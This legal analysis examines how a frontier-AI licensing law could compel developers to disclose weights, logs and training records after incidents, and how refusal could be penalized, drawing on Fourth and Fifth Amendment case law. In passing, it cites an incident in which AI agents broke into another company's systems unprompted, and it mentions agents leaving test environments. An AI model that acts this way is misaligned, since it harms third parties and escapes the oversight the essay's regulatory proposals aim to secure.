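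Justice Alito, writing for the majority, said that a state may punish someone for refusing a search that the police could lawfully carry out without his agreement, so the outcome depended on whether police may test a drunk-driving suspect without a warrant. Officers may generally search a person they arrest. To decide whether that power covers breath and blood tests, the majority weighed each test's intrusion on privacy against the state's need for it. A breath test takes about as much effort as blowing up a party balloon and leaves the police with no sample. A blood test pierces the skin, and police can keep the sample and learn other things from it. Breath tests also serve the state's purpose in most cases, and neither state gave a good reason for demanding the more intrusive test without a warrant. The majority therefore allowed warrantless breath tests after an arrest but not warrantless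 blood tests.

As a fallback, North Dakota argued that drivers had consented to blood tests by using the road. The majority replied that there must be a limit to the consequences a driver accepts that way, and that a driver does not consent to a blood test "on pain of committing a criminal offense". The majority noted that earlier opinions had approved of implied-consent laws with civil penalties and evidentiary consequences, and wrote that "nothing we say here should be read to cast doubt on them."

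Birchfield therefore won, and Bernard lost. Beylund's case went back to the state court, which had to reconsider whether he had agreed voluntarily, given that the officer's warning was partly wrong. In 2017 North Dakota's supreme court upheld his suspension, holding that the rule excluding illegally obtained evidence from criminal trials does not apply to license hearings. An AI regulator that got files by overstating its powers might also be able to use them to suspend a license, even if prosecutors could not use them in a criminal trial.

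To decide the limits of consent, the justices considered a test that the federal government had borrowed from property cases. The test requires a condition on driving to have a link, or "nexus", to the privilege of driving, and the penalty to be proportionate to the violation. The majority held that this test was the same in substance as the Fourth Amendment's ordinary requirement that a search be reasonable.

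Verrilli and colleagues argued for a rule more favorable to the states. Courts would ask only whether the condition was valid, and a state could then enforce a valid condition with its usual punishments, including criminal ones. The majority did not accept this for blood tests. A regulator defending the AI proposal could therefore win on the second premise, that the government may attach the condition, and still lose on the fourth, that the penalty for refusing is lawful.

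*Birchfield* is a weaker precedent for criminal penalties against AI developers than Bernard's loss suggests. Bernard had no right to refuse because the police had lawfully arrested him, and companies are not arrested after incidents. The majority also had practical reasons for not requiring a warrant. Police made more than 1.1 million arrests for impaired driving in 2014. North Dakota had nearly 7,000 drunk-driving arrests a year, with 51 district judges and 31 magistrates to handle warrants. A judge would have had little to decide, because every warrant would have authorized the same test. An AI regulator might make only a few demands a year, each covering different models, dates and files. A judge could review those demands without much work and might narrow them considerably. A criminal penalty for refusing a demand that no judge has reviewed would need some other basis, such as the rule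 for closely regulated industries.

### Applying the test to weights, logs and training records

A model's weights are closely linked to its deployment license when the model that caused the incident is the one on sale, because the weights determine how it will behave for customers. The link is weaker when a research model caused the incident and the regulator threatens the license for a different product. The regulator could still argue that the license depends on whether the company can contain its models, and that the same staff and systems contain both models.

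The larger problem is proportionality, because the government would keep a copy of the weights, as it would a blood sample. Testing on the developer's premises is less intrusive, and a court that followed *Birchfield* would ask why it was not enough. Suspending a developer's license for refusing on-site testing therefore looks proportionate, but suspending it for refusing to hand over a copy would be hard to justify unless on-site testing had already failed. Imprisoning an executive for withholding a copy that no court had ordered the developer to hand over would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

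The case for penalizing refusal is much stronger for logs, because they record the incident itself and have no good substitute. A developer could reasonably lose its license if it kept refusing a demand for the involved agents' logs from the days in question. A demand for every log from the past year would have the same weakness as a blood test, because most of what it revealed would be unrelated to the incident.

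Training records are an intermediate case. They are often the only evidence of why a model was inclined to misbehave, but they also include data sources, failed experiments and commercial plans that no investigation needs. A regulator could first request the test results and training changes relevant to the model's behavior in the incident, then ask for more if those did not explain it. A daily fine would be a proportionate penalty for refusing that narrow request. Suspending the license would be easier to defend once the regulator could show that the logs and its own tests had not revealed the cause.

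### Drug makers, brokers and court orders

US drug law already takes a company's product off the market if the company refuses an inspection. In 2012 Congress provided that a drug counts as adulterated if the owner of the plant that made it "delays, denies, or limits an inspection" or refuses to let inspectors in. Shipping an adulterated drug across state lines is a crime, so the company cannot lawfully sell pills from that plant, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to prove that anything is wrong with them. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

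An AI statute could copy the 2012 federal provision that treats a drug as adulterated if its maker refuses inspection. A model would count as unapproved for deployment while its developer withheld the required records. The penalty would be closely tied to the refusal, since it would cover only that model and could end when the developer complied. But the Supreme Court has not ruled on the 2012 provision, and a refusal is easier to treat as suspicious in the drug industry, which has worked under federal inspection for generations. Drug law also limits what inspectors may see, generally excluding financial and pricing data.

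A refusal penalty can fail because of bad drafting, as one did in an earlier version of the drug law. A court convicted the head of an apple-processing company in Washington State for refusing to let federal inspectors into his factory. The statute made refusal a crime, but it also told inspectors to get permission before entering. An appeals court reversed the conviction, and in *United States v. Cardiff* (1952) the Supreme Court upheld the reversal because the statute did not give fair warning that an owner had no right to withhold permission. Congress rewrote the law the next year. A statute for AI developers could easily repeat this mistake if it made refusal a crime but also referred to the developer's consent.

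Stockbrokers face a harsher personal penalty. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its Rule 8210 requires firms and their staff to hand over records and testify when it investigates. A broker who ignores a request altogether is usually barred from the industry. FINRA's predecessor expelled the brokerage firm PAZ Securities and barred its president for life after they did not respond to information requests. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., first sent the case back because the SEC had not explained why such severe sanctions served a protective purpose. The court upheld the sanctions in 2009, after the SEC gave its reasons.

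FINRA can do this partly because it is private. In *D.L. Cromwell Investments v. NASD Regulation* (2002), a federal appeals court in New York held that brokers could not use the Fifth Amendment to resist a demand for testimony from FINRA's predecessor, because the predecessor was not acting for the government. An industry body for AI developers could write a similar rule into its membership terms. The body would have little power, though, unless the law required developers to join, as it requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA. Courts have also begun to limit what Congress can leave to such bodies. In 2024, the appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body with the power to end a developer's business would likely need similar government review.

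Severe penalties are legally safest after a judge has ordered disclosure. In 2023, a court ordered Twitter to turn over data from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant, and the company delayed while it fought a separate order not to tell him. The judge set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling every day after that. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000, and an appeals court upheld the fine. Fines like this are civil because the company can stop them by obeying. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court required a jury trial for huge contempt fines against a union for its conduct during a strike, but it distinguished those fines from ones that pressure someone to perform a single, easily verified act. Handing over a specified set of logs is such an act, so a regulator should ask the judge for an order that lists the files instead of a general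 order to "cooperate fully with the investigation," which would not qualify.

### Whether an agency can impose the fine itself

The SEC once had the power to fine people for securities fraud in its own proceedings, without going to court. It ordered George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm to pay $300,000 this way. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that imposing the fine without a jury trial violated the Seventh Amendment. The justices relied mainly on the nature of the penalty, because a fine meant to punish is the kind of remedy that courts with juries traditionally awarded. They found further support in the resemblance between securities fraud and the older offense of common-law fraud.

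An AI regulator could argue that refusing to give records to an agency does not resemble any common-law claim. In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed workplace safety fines without a jury partly because Congress had created new duties, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. But the emphasis on punishment in *Jarkesy* makes this argument a risky basis for a new statute.

The Supreme Court approved a safer design on June 4, 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered the major wireless carriers to pay fines for mishandling customers' location data, including about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. A carrier that received such an order could pay and appeal to a court without a jury, or it could refuse to pay. If it refused, the Justice Department had five years to sue for the money before a jury that owed no deference to the FCC's findings. AT&T and Verizon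 paid, appealed and argued that the procedure had denied them their right to a jury.

The carriers lost by eight votes to one. *FCC v. AT&T* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the fines were lawful because the FCC's orders did not bind anyone until the government won a trial. The carriers owed no interest and faced no penalty for not paying, and the FCC could not hold an unpaid order against them in its other decisions. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T Inc*, the majority compared the orders to a right-to-sue letter, the notice that lets a worker bring a discrimination case. Justice Thomas agreed about the jury right but would have refunded the carriers because they had believed in good faith that they had to pay.

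This ruling creates a problem for an agency that both fines a developer and controls its license. If the agency could suspend the license over an unpaid fine, the fine would have a serious effect before any trial, and the court's reason for upholding the FCC's fines would no longer apply. The statute should therefore forbid the agency from counting an unpaid fine against the license. It could still let the agency suspend the license for the refusal to disclose, after a hearing on that question alone.

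Suspending a developer's license until it produces the files would probably not require a jury trial, because the suspension is not a money penalty and the developer could end it by complying. The Supreme Court has not decided this question, and a permanent revocation meant to punish would be easier to challenge.

Congress could also avoid the jury problem by having the government sue from the start. The July FRONTIER Act and the state AI laws do this by having attorneys general sue for fines. The Congressional Research Service also suggested letting the company choose between the agency's own hearing and a federal court. Either route takes time, so an agency that needs files quickly would do better to ask a judge for an order backed by daily contempt fines.

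The table sets out how each penalty would probably fare if an AI licensing law adopted it.

| Penalty for refusing | Main authority | Likely fate for an AI license |
|---|---|---|
| Short suspension, with a hearing within days | *Mackey*; *Barchi* | Plausible for a flat refusal, doubtful for a partial one |
| Suspension or revocation after a hearing | *Bell*; *Batchelder* | Strongest option, if the demand has a link to the incident |
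| Refusal as evidence | *Neville*; *Hammond Packing*; contrary rule for drivers in *Elliott* | Valid against a company, but weak proof when it has a good reason to refuse |
| Daily fine won in court | *St. Regis*; *Bajakajian* | Valid, though very large totals invite challenge |
| Binding fine set by the agency | *Jarkesy* | Probably invalid |
| Agency fine with no effect until a jury trial | *FCC v. AT&T* | Valid, if the agency cannot hold it against the license |
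| Model barred from sale until the developer complies | 2012 drug inspection law | Plausible, but untested in the Supreme Court |
| Expulsion by a private industry body | FINRA Rule 8210; *PAZ Securities*; *Alpine* | Plausible with prior government review |
| Daily contempt fine after a court order | *Bagwell*; the Twitter case | Valid, if the order names specific files |
| Criminal penalty without a court order | *Birchfield*; *Cardiff* | Almost certainly invalid for a copy of the weights, doubtful for logs |

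## Inspecting a licensed business without a warrant

Courts assume that anyone who enters certain heavily regulated trades has accepted inspection, much like implied consent for drivers, and officials can sometimes inspect those businesses without a warrant. If this rule covered frontier AI, a regulator might be able to demand files after an incident and penalize a refusal before any judge reviewed the demand. It probably doesn't cover frontier AI today, and a new licensing statute would not quickly change that.

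### From liquor to junkyards

The government lost the first of these cases. Federal agents suspected a New York caterer of breaking liquor tax law and asked to see a locked storeroom. The company's president asked whether they had a warrant, and an agent broke the lock. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could set special inspection rules for liquor sellers, whom governments had long supervised. But Congress had only made refusing entry an offense, punishable by a $500 fine. It had not authorized agents to break in.

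Two years later, in *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court upheld a warrantless search of a storeroom belonging to a pawnbroker with a federal license to sell sporting guns. When the pawnbroker asked for a warrant, the Treasury agent showed him the statute instead. He let the agent in, and the agent found two sawed-off rifles. The Court reasoned that a dealer who accepts a federal license knows that inspectors will examine his records and guns. This is close to the theory behind the AI proposal, but the Court also wrote that the legality of such a search depends "not on consent but on the authority of a valid statute". A developer's signature on a license application would therefore matter less than the limits that Congress wrote into the law.

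In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Court refused to extend the rule to every employer. Federal law let workplace safety inspectors enter any business in interstate commerce, and the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical company turned one away. The Court ruled for him because an owner subject only to ordinary wage and safety rules has no reason to think he has given up his privacy.

By contrast, the Supreme Court upheld warrantless mine inspections in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which concerned a stone quarry. The quarry had a good argument that federal inspection of its industry was too new to count as a tradition. The majority answered that a test based only on age would exempt new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, from warrantless inspection. It gave more weight to how thorough and regular the inspections were. Congress had also forbidden mine inspectors to force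 their way in. If an operator refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an injunction, and the operator could raise privacy objections there.

The current test comes from *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five plainclothes officers walked into Joseph Burger's Brooklyn junkyard at about noon and asked for his license and the book in which the law required him to list his vehicles and parts. He had neither. The officers checked identification numbers, found stolen vehicles and arrested him. New York had passed the licensing law in 1973 and added the inspections in 1979, but the majority treated auto dismantling as a new branch of the junk trade, which the city had inspected without warrants for at least 140 years. They upheld the search and set three requirements for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

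1. The government must have a substantial interest behind its regulations.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulations work.
3. The statute must do the job of a warrant, by telling owners what inspectors may examine and by limiting the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

### Hotel registers and the right to object first

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, keep the register for 90 days, and show it to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel owners sued, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four.

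Justice Sotomayor, writing for the majority, assumed that the inspections served a regulatory purpose and not just crime control, but held that the city still had to offer owners pre-compliance review, a chance to have a neutral decision-maker examine the demand before they could be penalized for refusing it. Without that review, police could search a hotel ten times a day for three months, find nothing, and still arrest the owner the next time he refused.

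The majority thought this would burden the police very little. An officer could issue an administrative subpoena without probable cause, and most owners would comply. An owner who objected could ask an administrative law judge, a hearing officer inside an agency, to cancel the subpoena. If the officer reasonably suspected that the owner would alter the register before the hearing, he could guard it until then. The ruling left the duty to keep registers in place.

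Los Angeles also argued that hotels were closely regulated. The majority replied that in 45 years the Court had put only four industries in that category: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It found no comparable danger inherent in running a hotel. The city pointed to hotel licenses, taxes and sanitary rules, but every business in Los Angeles needs a license. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought hotels qualified and that a quick look at a guest register was plainly reasonable, given how often criminals use motels to hold smuggled migrants or sell sex with children.

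A later Texas dispute looks a lot like the AI proposal. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Spirit AeroSystems had built the fuselage. That March the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into 737 incidents and demanded Spirit's records under a century-old statute that requires companies to open their books "immediately". A company that refused would forfeit its right to do business in Texas, and the responsible manager could be jailed for up to 180 days. The demand covered fuselage manufacturing and inspections, but also Spirit's diversity initiatives and pay plans.

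The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *Spirit Aerosystems v. Paxton* (2025) that the statute as written violated *Patel* because the attorney general could impose the penalties before any review. He had given Spirit extra weeks to respond, but that did not fix the problem because he could end the grace period at any time. By then, the Texas Supreme Court had read a right to review into the statute in a different case, despite the word "immediately", according to the law firm Steptoe's *Texas Attorney General Maintains Authority to Demand Inspection of Business Records*. The Fifth Circuit therefore sent Spirit's case back.

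An AI license condition modeled on the Texas law would have the same defect if the regulator could revoke the license before anyone reviewed its demand. A driver can lose a license that quickly for refusing a breath test, but police don't need a warrant for a breath test after an arrest. A regulator would need a similar exception to the warrant requirement for a developer's files, and the obvious candidate is the rule for closely regulated industries.

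### Whether frontier AI could qualify

Courts have been wary of treating more industries as closely regulated. The Fifth Circuit considers the history of warrantless searches in the industry, how extensively it is regulated, whether other states regulate it similarly, and whether it would threaten the public if unregulated. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023), it applied these factors to charter boats, which take small groups out fishing. A federal rule required the owners to install devices that reported each boat's position at least once an hour, even on personal trips. The government argued that fishing is closely regulated. Two of the three judges replied that the relevant industry was charter fishing, which accounts for about 0.2 percent of fishing in the Gulf, and that the government had no evidence of warrantless searches there. The court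 struck down the rule on other grounds, so the two judges' doubts about the Fourth Amendment did not decide the case.

A Kansas case is worse for the proposal, because the state's law treated kennel owners who accepted a license as having consented to inspections without a warrant. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the Tenth Circuit told the trial court to decide whether kennels were closely regulated. It also revived the owners' claim that the state could not make a license depend on giving up Fourth Amendment rights, according to a case summary on animallaw.info. The trial court then found that 34 years of regulation was too short a history and that only nine other states had similar inspections, according to the site's summary of the later ruling. It blocked the law in June 2025, according to *In NCLA Amicus Win, District Court Topples Kansas Dog Kennel No-Warrant Inspection Regime* (2025),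 by the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which supported the owners.

The history factor would weigh against warrantless inspection of frontier AI companies. No American agency has a practice of inspecting AI companies without a warrant, and the three state laws on frontier developers do not create one. Kansas kennels had been regulated for decades longer, and their history still did not justify warrantless inspection.

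The government would have a much stronger argument on danger. The majority in *Patel* said that hotels, like almost any business, can serve criminals but are not dangerous in themselves. Many uses of AI also fit that description. But in the Hugging Face break-in, the agents attacked another company without any criminal customer telling them to, which makes a frontier model more like a mine than a hotel. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor, not a requirement, so it cannot settle the question alone, but it would help the government most where there is little history of regulation.

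The narrow definitions that defeated the charter-boat rule could also help a regulator. In 2019 the Fifth Circuit refused to call medicine a closely regulated industry but suggested that doctors who prescribe controlled substances might qualify. Congress could likewise regulate only the few companies that train the most capable models rather than the whole software industry. Some lower courts have applied the exception for closely regulated industries more broadly than the Supreme Court has, extending it to trucking and to dealers in precious metals. The Institute for Justice, which litigates against these inspections, complains in *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* that lower courts have ignored the Supreme Court's insistence on keeping the exception narrow. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers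 New York, in its *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York Second Circuit*.

It is harder to say whether a licensing statute could itself make AI closely regulated. The best argument that it could is that the Supreme Court counted New York's own licensing law when it decided that Burger's trade was closely regulated, and that it upheld the search in *Biswell* only four years after Congress passed the Gun Control Act. The justices in *Dewey* were also plainly worried about putting a new nuclear industry beyond the reach of warrantless inspections. The objection is that the reasoning is circular. If Congress could remove a company's privacy by announcing that it had none, it could do so for any business, as it tried to do with every employer before *Barlow's*. In *Patel*, the majority said the city "wisely" did not argue that the register ordinance made hotels closely regulated.

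The objection seems stronger for a law in its first years. In *Burger*, the Supreme Court could point to a long history of regulating junk dealers, and a judge would look for a similar history for frontier AI. Export controls and telecommunications rules might qualify, though neither involves officials routinely inspecting software companies. A detailed licensing law would have a much better chance of being upheld after years of regular inspections.

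In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court refused to follow *Burger* and rejected the exception under the state constitution. If New York turned its registration system for AI developers into a license, the state would probably need to offer pre-compliance review even if federal law did not require it.

### *Burger* applied to a demand after an incident

Even if a court accepted that frontier AI was closely regulated, the regulator would still have to meet the three requirements from *Burger*, and a trade's long history does not guarantee success. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Fourth Amendment Walks Into a Bar* (2026) reports that a federal court held Michigan's warrantless liquor inspection law unconstitutional that year, even though the court agreed that liquor is closely regulated.

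The government would easily show a substantial interest in preventing another break-in or something worse, but it would have more trouble showing that it needed to act without a warrant. Inspectors surprise junkyards because stolen parts move through them quickly, whereas a developer that has just had a serious incident is expecting the regulator. The regulator would mainly worry that the developer might delete its logs. In *Patel*, the majority addressed the same worry about hotel registers by saying that officers could guard the records while a judge considered the owner's objection, or get a warrant without telling the owner. A preservation order would similarly protect a developer's logs.

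A ruling about lobster boats shows how the government might meet this requirement. Maine makes federally licensed lobstermen carry a device that reports their position once a minute whenever the boat is in the water. In *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld the rule. The court said the government must show that it needs to search without a warrant, but does not have to use the least intrusive method. The state would get unreliable data if owners chose when their boats reported. The lobstermen had conceded that their industry was closely regulated, so the court did not decide that point. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as reported in ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026).

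The lobster rule resembles a duty to send the regulator a hash of every model version, or an automatic alert whenever an agent leaves its test environment. These reports would be useless if the regulator needed a warrant for each one. A warrant requirement wouldn't make a one-time demand for a developer's files useless.

Whether the condition meets the last requirement, a substitute for a warrant, depends on who decides that an incident has occurred. A clear trigger, such as a model's unauthorized entry into another company's computers, limits the regulator's choice of whom to search better than a schedule of inspections would. But the regulator needs the power to invoke the condition on its own, and the more discretion the law gives it, the less well the trigger substitutes for a warrant. *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*, by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which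 represented the lobsterman in *Thompson*, describes how a court rejected a cannabis inspection program for leaving officers too much discretion. A short review after the regulator invokes the condition would solve this problem, but a regulator with that review in its statute hardly needs the exception to the warrant requirement.

### Tests after rail accidents

The Supreme Court has approved a search program triggered by accidents. Federal rules required railroads to collect blood and urine from a train's crew after a major accident, even if no one suspected the workers of anything. A major accident was one that involved a death, a release of hazardous material along with an injury or evacuation, or at least $500,000 of damage to railroad property. A worker who refused the tests could not do safety-sensitive work for nine months, though he could get a hearing on the refusal. Railway unions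 sued, and in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) seven justices upheld the rules.

The program had most of the parts of the AI proposal: a defined incident, an automatic duty to disclose, and the loss of permission to work for anyone who refused. The justices upheld it under the "special needs" doctrine, which allows some searches without a warrant when the government has a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement. They emphasized the value of learning what causes major accidents, which is also the main reason to want a developer's logs. They also thought rail workers expected less privacy because the government regulated their industry for safety.

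They also had reasons for not getting a warrant that an AI regulator would lack. Alcohol and drugs leave the body, so waiting for a warrant could destroy the evidence. Since every crew member took the same test after the same kind of accident, there were "virtually no facts for a neutral magistrate to evaluate". Demands for a developer's training records differ each time, so a judge would have plenty to evaluate.

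Congress could model part of the license condition on the rail program. After any qualifying incident, every developer would have to deliver the same package within a fixed time: the model's version identifier and hash, the settings it ran with, and a set number of days of logs from the agents involved. The regulator would have no discretion over the contents. This package would fit the reasoning in *Skinner* best, but *Patel* came later, and a cautious drafter would still let the developer object. Requests for training records or tests on the weights need tailoring, so they would go through ordinary review.

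### How crash investigators get evidence

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates plane crashes and serious rail, ship, pipeline and highway accidents. It has the kind of access the AI proposal seeks, and most of that access depends on rules that apply before a crash. Aviation rules require airliners to carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, and after an accident the airline must preserve the recorders, the wreckage and related records until the board takes custody or releases them. Board investigators who show credentials and a written notice may enter the accident site, and may inspect records and facilities related to the accident at reasonable hours. The board can also issue subpoenas. If a company refuses an inspection or a subpoena, the board can ask a federal court to order compliance.

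The board finds the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations. It does not license anybody or fine airlines for unsafe flying, and the law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Congress also restricts the release of cockpit recordings. These limits give companies less to fear from cooperating. They also make it clear that the board's purpose is not prosecution, which helps justify warrantless inspections under the Fourth Amendment. The FBI takes over as lead investigator if the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, determines that the circumstances reasonably indicate that an intentional crime may have caused the accident.

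Manufacturers want to take part in investigations because they learn early what went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board usually invites them to provide technical help. After Boeing shared unreleased details of the Alaska Airlines investigation with reporters in June 2024, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information. An agency investigating AI incidents could offer developers a similar exchange of early information for technical help, and METR's experience with OpenAI suggests that some would accept.

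The Alaska Airlines investigation also shows that the power to demand records doesn't help when the records don't exist. The cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident by the time anyone secured it. Investigators had all the legal power they needed to demand Boeing's paperwork, but the company could find no record of the work in which its employees had opened the panel and left out the bolts that held it. In March 2024 the safety board's chair told senators that Boeing had still not named the workers on the team that handled such panels, and the company sent the names that day.

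### What a license adds to a subpoena

An AI regulator that could not use the exception could still issue an administrative subpoena, which has to meet only a low legal standard. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a newspaper publisher refused to give its records to the official who enforced the federal minimum wage law, arguing that he first had to show that the law covered the company. The Supreme Court held that it was enough that Congress had authorized the inquiry, the records were relevant, and the demand was not excessive. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could subpoena a developer's logs without first proving that a serious incident had occurred, since the purpose of the inquiry is to find that out.

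Four years later, in *Morton Salt*, the Court upheld the FTC's demand for reports on whether salt producers were obeying an earlier order. It said an agency could seek such information even out of "nothing more than official curiosity". It also gave a reason that sounds like implied consent for corporations: "Favors from government often carry with them an enhanced measure of regulation."

If the regulator feared that a developer would destroy evidence, it could ask a judge for an administrative inspection warrant, which requires less proof than a criminal warrant but must serve a regulatory purpose. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue an administrative warrant for a workplace immigration raid because the government had not met the standard for a criminal search, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative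 Inspection Warrant*.

Because the standard for subpoenas is so low, a license condition adds almost nothing to the government's right to see existing documents. A subpoena does require an agency with authority over the subject, and the FTC has to fit AI accidents into consumer protection law. Congress could fix that without requiring licenses by giving an agency the power to investigate AI incidents. It could also require developers to keep logs, as Los Angeles could still require hotels to keep registers after *Patel*.

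A subpoena can produce files and witnesses, but it is an awkward way to make a developer do things, such as decrypt a model and help investigators test it for a week. A license condition can spell out those duties in advance, so the developer can plan for them.

The other advantage is speed. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, subpoenaed the rig's owner, Transocean. The company argued that the board had no jurisdiction over the accident, and the Fifth Circuit did not uphold the subpoenas until September 2014, more than four years after the explosion. Transocean kept operating throughout, and the delay cost it mainly legal fees. A developer whose license was at stake would have a reason to resolve such a dispute quickly.

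That reason no longer applies if the review can take four years. The statute would need to set a timetable. The developer would have to preserve the evidence immediately and would have a few days to object. A judge or hearing officer would then rule within perhaps two weeks, and the license would be suspended only if the developer lost and still refused to comply. The developer could ask an appeals court to pause the suspension, but it would have to show that its objection was likely to succeed.

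## People the firm cannot consent for

A license condition binds the company that accepts it. The company's engineers and the customers whose conversations it logs have not accepted the condition, but a regulator investigating a serious incident will want to question the engineers and may need to read some of the conversations.

One person generally can't waive another's constitutional rights. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), a hotel clerk let police search a guest's room while he was out. The Supreme Court held the search unlawful because the clerk could not waive the guest's right. Similarly, a developer can promise to give its own records to the government, but that promise does not waive the rights of its staff or users.

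### Records the company must produce

In the hypothetical hosting company case, the developer objected that the government would use its training records against it in court. This fails as a Fifth Amendment argument because of the collective entity rule, which dates from the Supreme Court's *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). Prosecutors investigating a tobacco company under antitrust law had subpoenaed its papers from an employee named Hale, who refused, citing the privilege against self-incrimination. The Court held that a corporation is a creature of the state and has no such privilege, and that an employee cannot claim one on its behalf. The Court later applied the rule to a dissolved corporation, a labor union and a law partnership, according to Raush's *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine*.

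In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), a tax case, the Court held that the privilege does not protect the contents of existing documents, because nobody forced the author to write them. Handing them over can still amount to testimony, since it admits that the papers exist, that the person has them and that they are genuine. Randy Braswell, the sole shareholder of two corporations, used this reasoning to resist a subpoena for their records. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), five justices ruled against him. They reasoned that someone who produces corporate records acts for the corporation, so the admission is the corporation's, not his. Prosecutors therefore may not tell a jury that he personally produced them.

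This reasoning easily covers weights and logs. They exist before any investigator asks for them, and the engineer who copies them onto a disk acts for a company, which has no privilege against self-incrimination.

The exceptions are narrow. The majority in *Braswell* left open the case of a custodian who is the company's only officer and employee, since a jury would know who had produced the files. The First Circuit rejected that argument from a man who was the sole shareholder, director, officer and employee of his corporations. Even if a court accepted it, it would not apply to frontier developers, because none is that small.

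Former employees are a more realistic problem. Raush reports that the Second, Third and Ninth Circuits let them claim the privilege for company documents they still hold, while the Eleventh and D.C. Circuits do not. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where most American frontier developers are headquartered. An engineer there who quit after an incident and kept copies of the logs might lawfully refuse to hand them over. That matters much less if the license condition has already made the company preserve the originals.

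A separate rule covers records that the law requires people to keep. During the Second World War, federal price controls required a fruit and produce wholesaler to keep records of his sales. When the government subpoenaed them, he claimed the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the privilege does not protect records kept under a valid regulation. The Court later limited the rule to records that have some public character, that the business would normally keep, and that are required by a regulatory scheme not aimed at criminals. A duty to keep logs would probably qualify, as long as it applied to every licensed developer and served safety.

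For the company, the required records rule is a backup, because the company has no Fifth Amendment privilege to overcome. The rule could matter more for an individual, such as a contractor who runs agents in his own name or the engineer with the laptop.

*California v. Byers* (1971) is a useful guide to incident reports that a person has to sign. California required drivers in an accident to stop and leave a name and address, and Byers argued that this forced him to incriminate himself. Five justices rejected the argument, without agreeing on a single opinion. An incident form looks much like California's requirement if it asks an engineer only for a name, a date and a model version, but not if it asks him to describe his own mistakes.

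Calls to reconsider the collective entity rule have come mostly from lawyers. Burton, Murphy and Meredith (2017) saw an opportunity to revisit the rule in Justice Gorsuch's arrival and in then-recent decisions giving corporations more First Amendment rights. They noted that some justices had been uneasy about applying the rule to small corporations. Miller & Chevalier's *Is It Time to Revisit the Corporate Privilege Against Compelled Self-Incrimination?* raises the same question but acknowledges that the law has been settled for more than a century.

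The judges who have come closest to calling for change were concerned with individuals. In *United States v. Hubbell*, Thomas (2000), joined by Justice Scalia, wrote that the act-of-production doctrine may not fit the Fifth Amendment's original meaning. Gorsuch raised a similar doubt in 2018. Their view would let a person withhold more of his own papers, but it would not by itself give a corporation any privilege. The Justice Department (2019) urged the Supreme Court not to hear a challenge to the rule, and the Court declined to hear it. Even if the justices overruled *Braswell*, the company would still have to produce the files and could send a different employee to deliver them.

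Company records can be quite personal. In March 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give portions of its president's journal to newspapers and authors suing it for copyright infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### Questioning the engineers

The logs may show that someone dismissed a security alert. To learn why, investigators have to ask that person, and spoken answers get far more protection than files. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), a union official who had to produce the union's books said he didn't have them, and the Supreme Court held that he could refuse to say where they were. If a model is encrypted, the company must produce a key stored in its systems, but an engineer who knows a passphrase that nobody wrote down could cite *Curcio* to argue that asking for it is a demand for testimony.

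The leading case on threats to a person's job began when New Jersey's attorney general investigated police officers in two towns for fixing traffic tickets. Before questioning each officer, investigators warned him that prosecutors could use his answers and that he could refuse to answer, but that he would lose his job if he refused. The officers talked, and prosecutors used their statements to convict them. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the threat had coerced the statements. On the same day, in *Spevack v. Klein*, the Court held that New York could not disbar a lawyer for invoking the privilege against self-incrimination.

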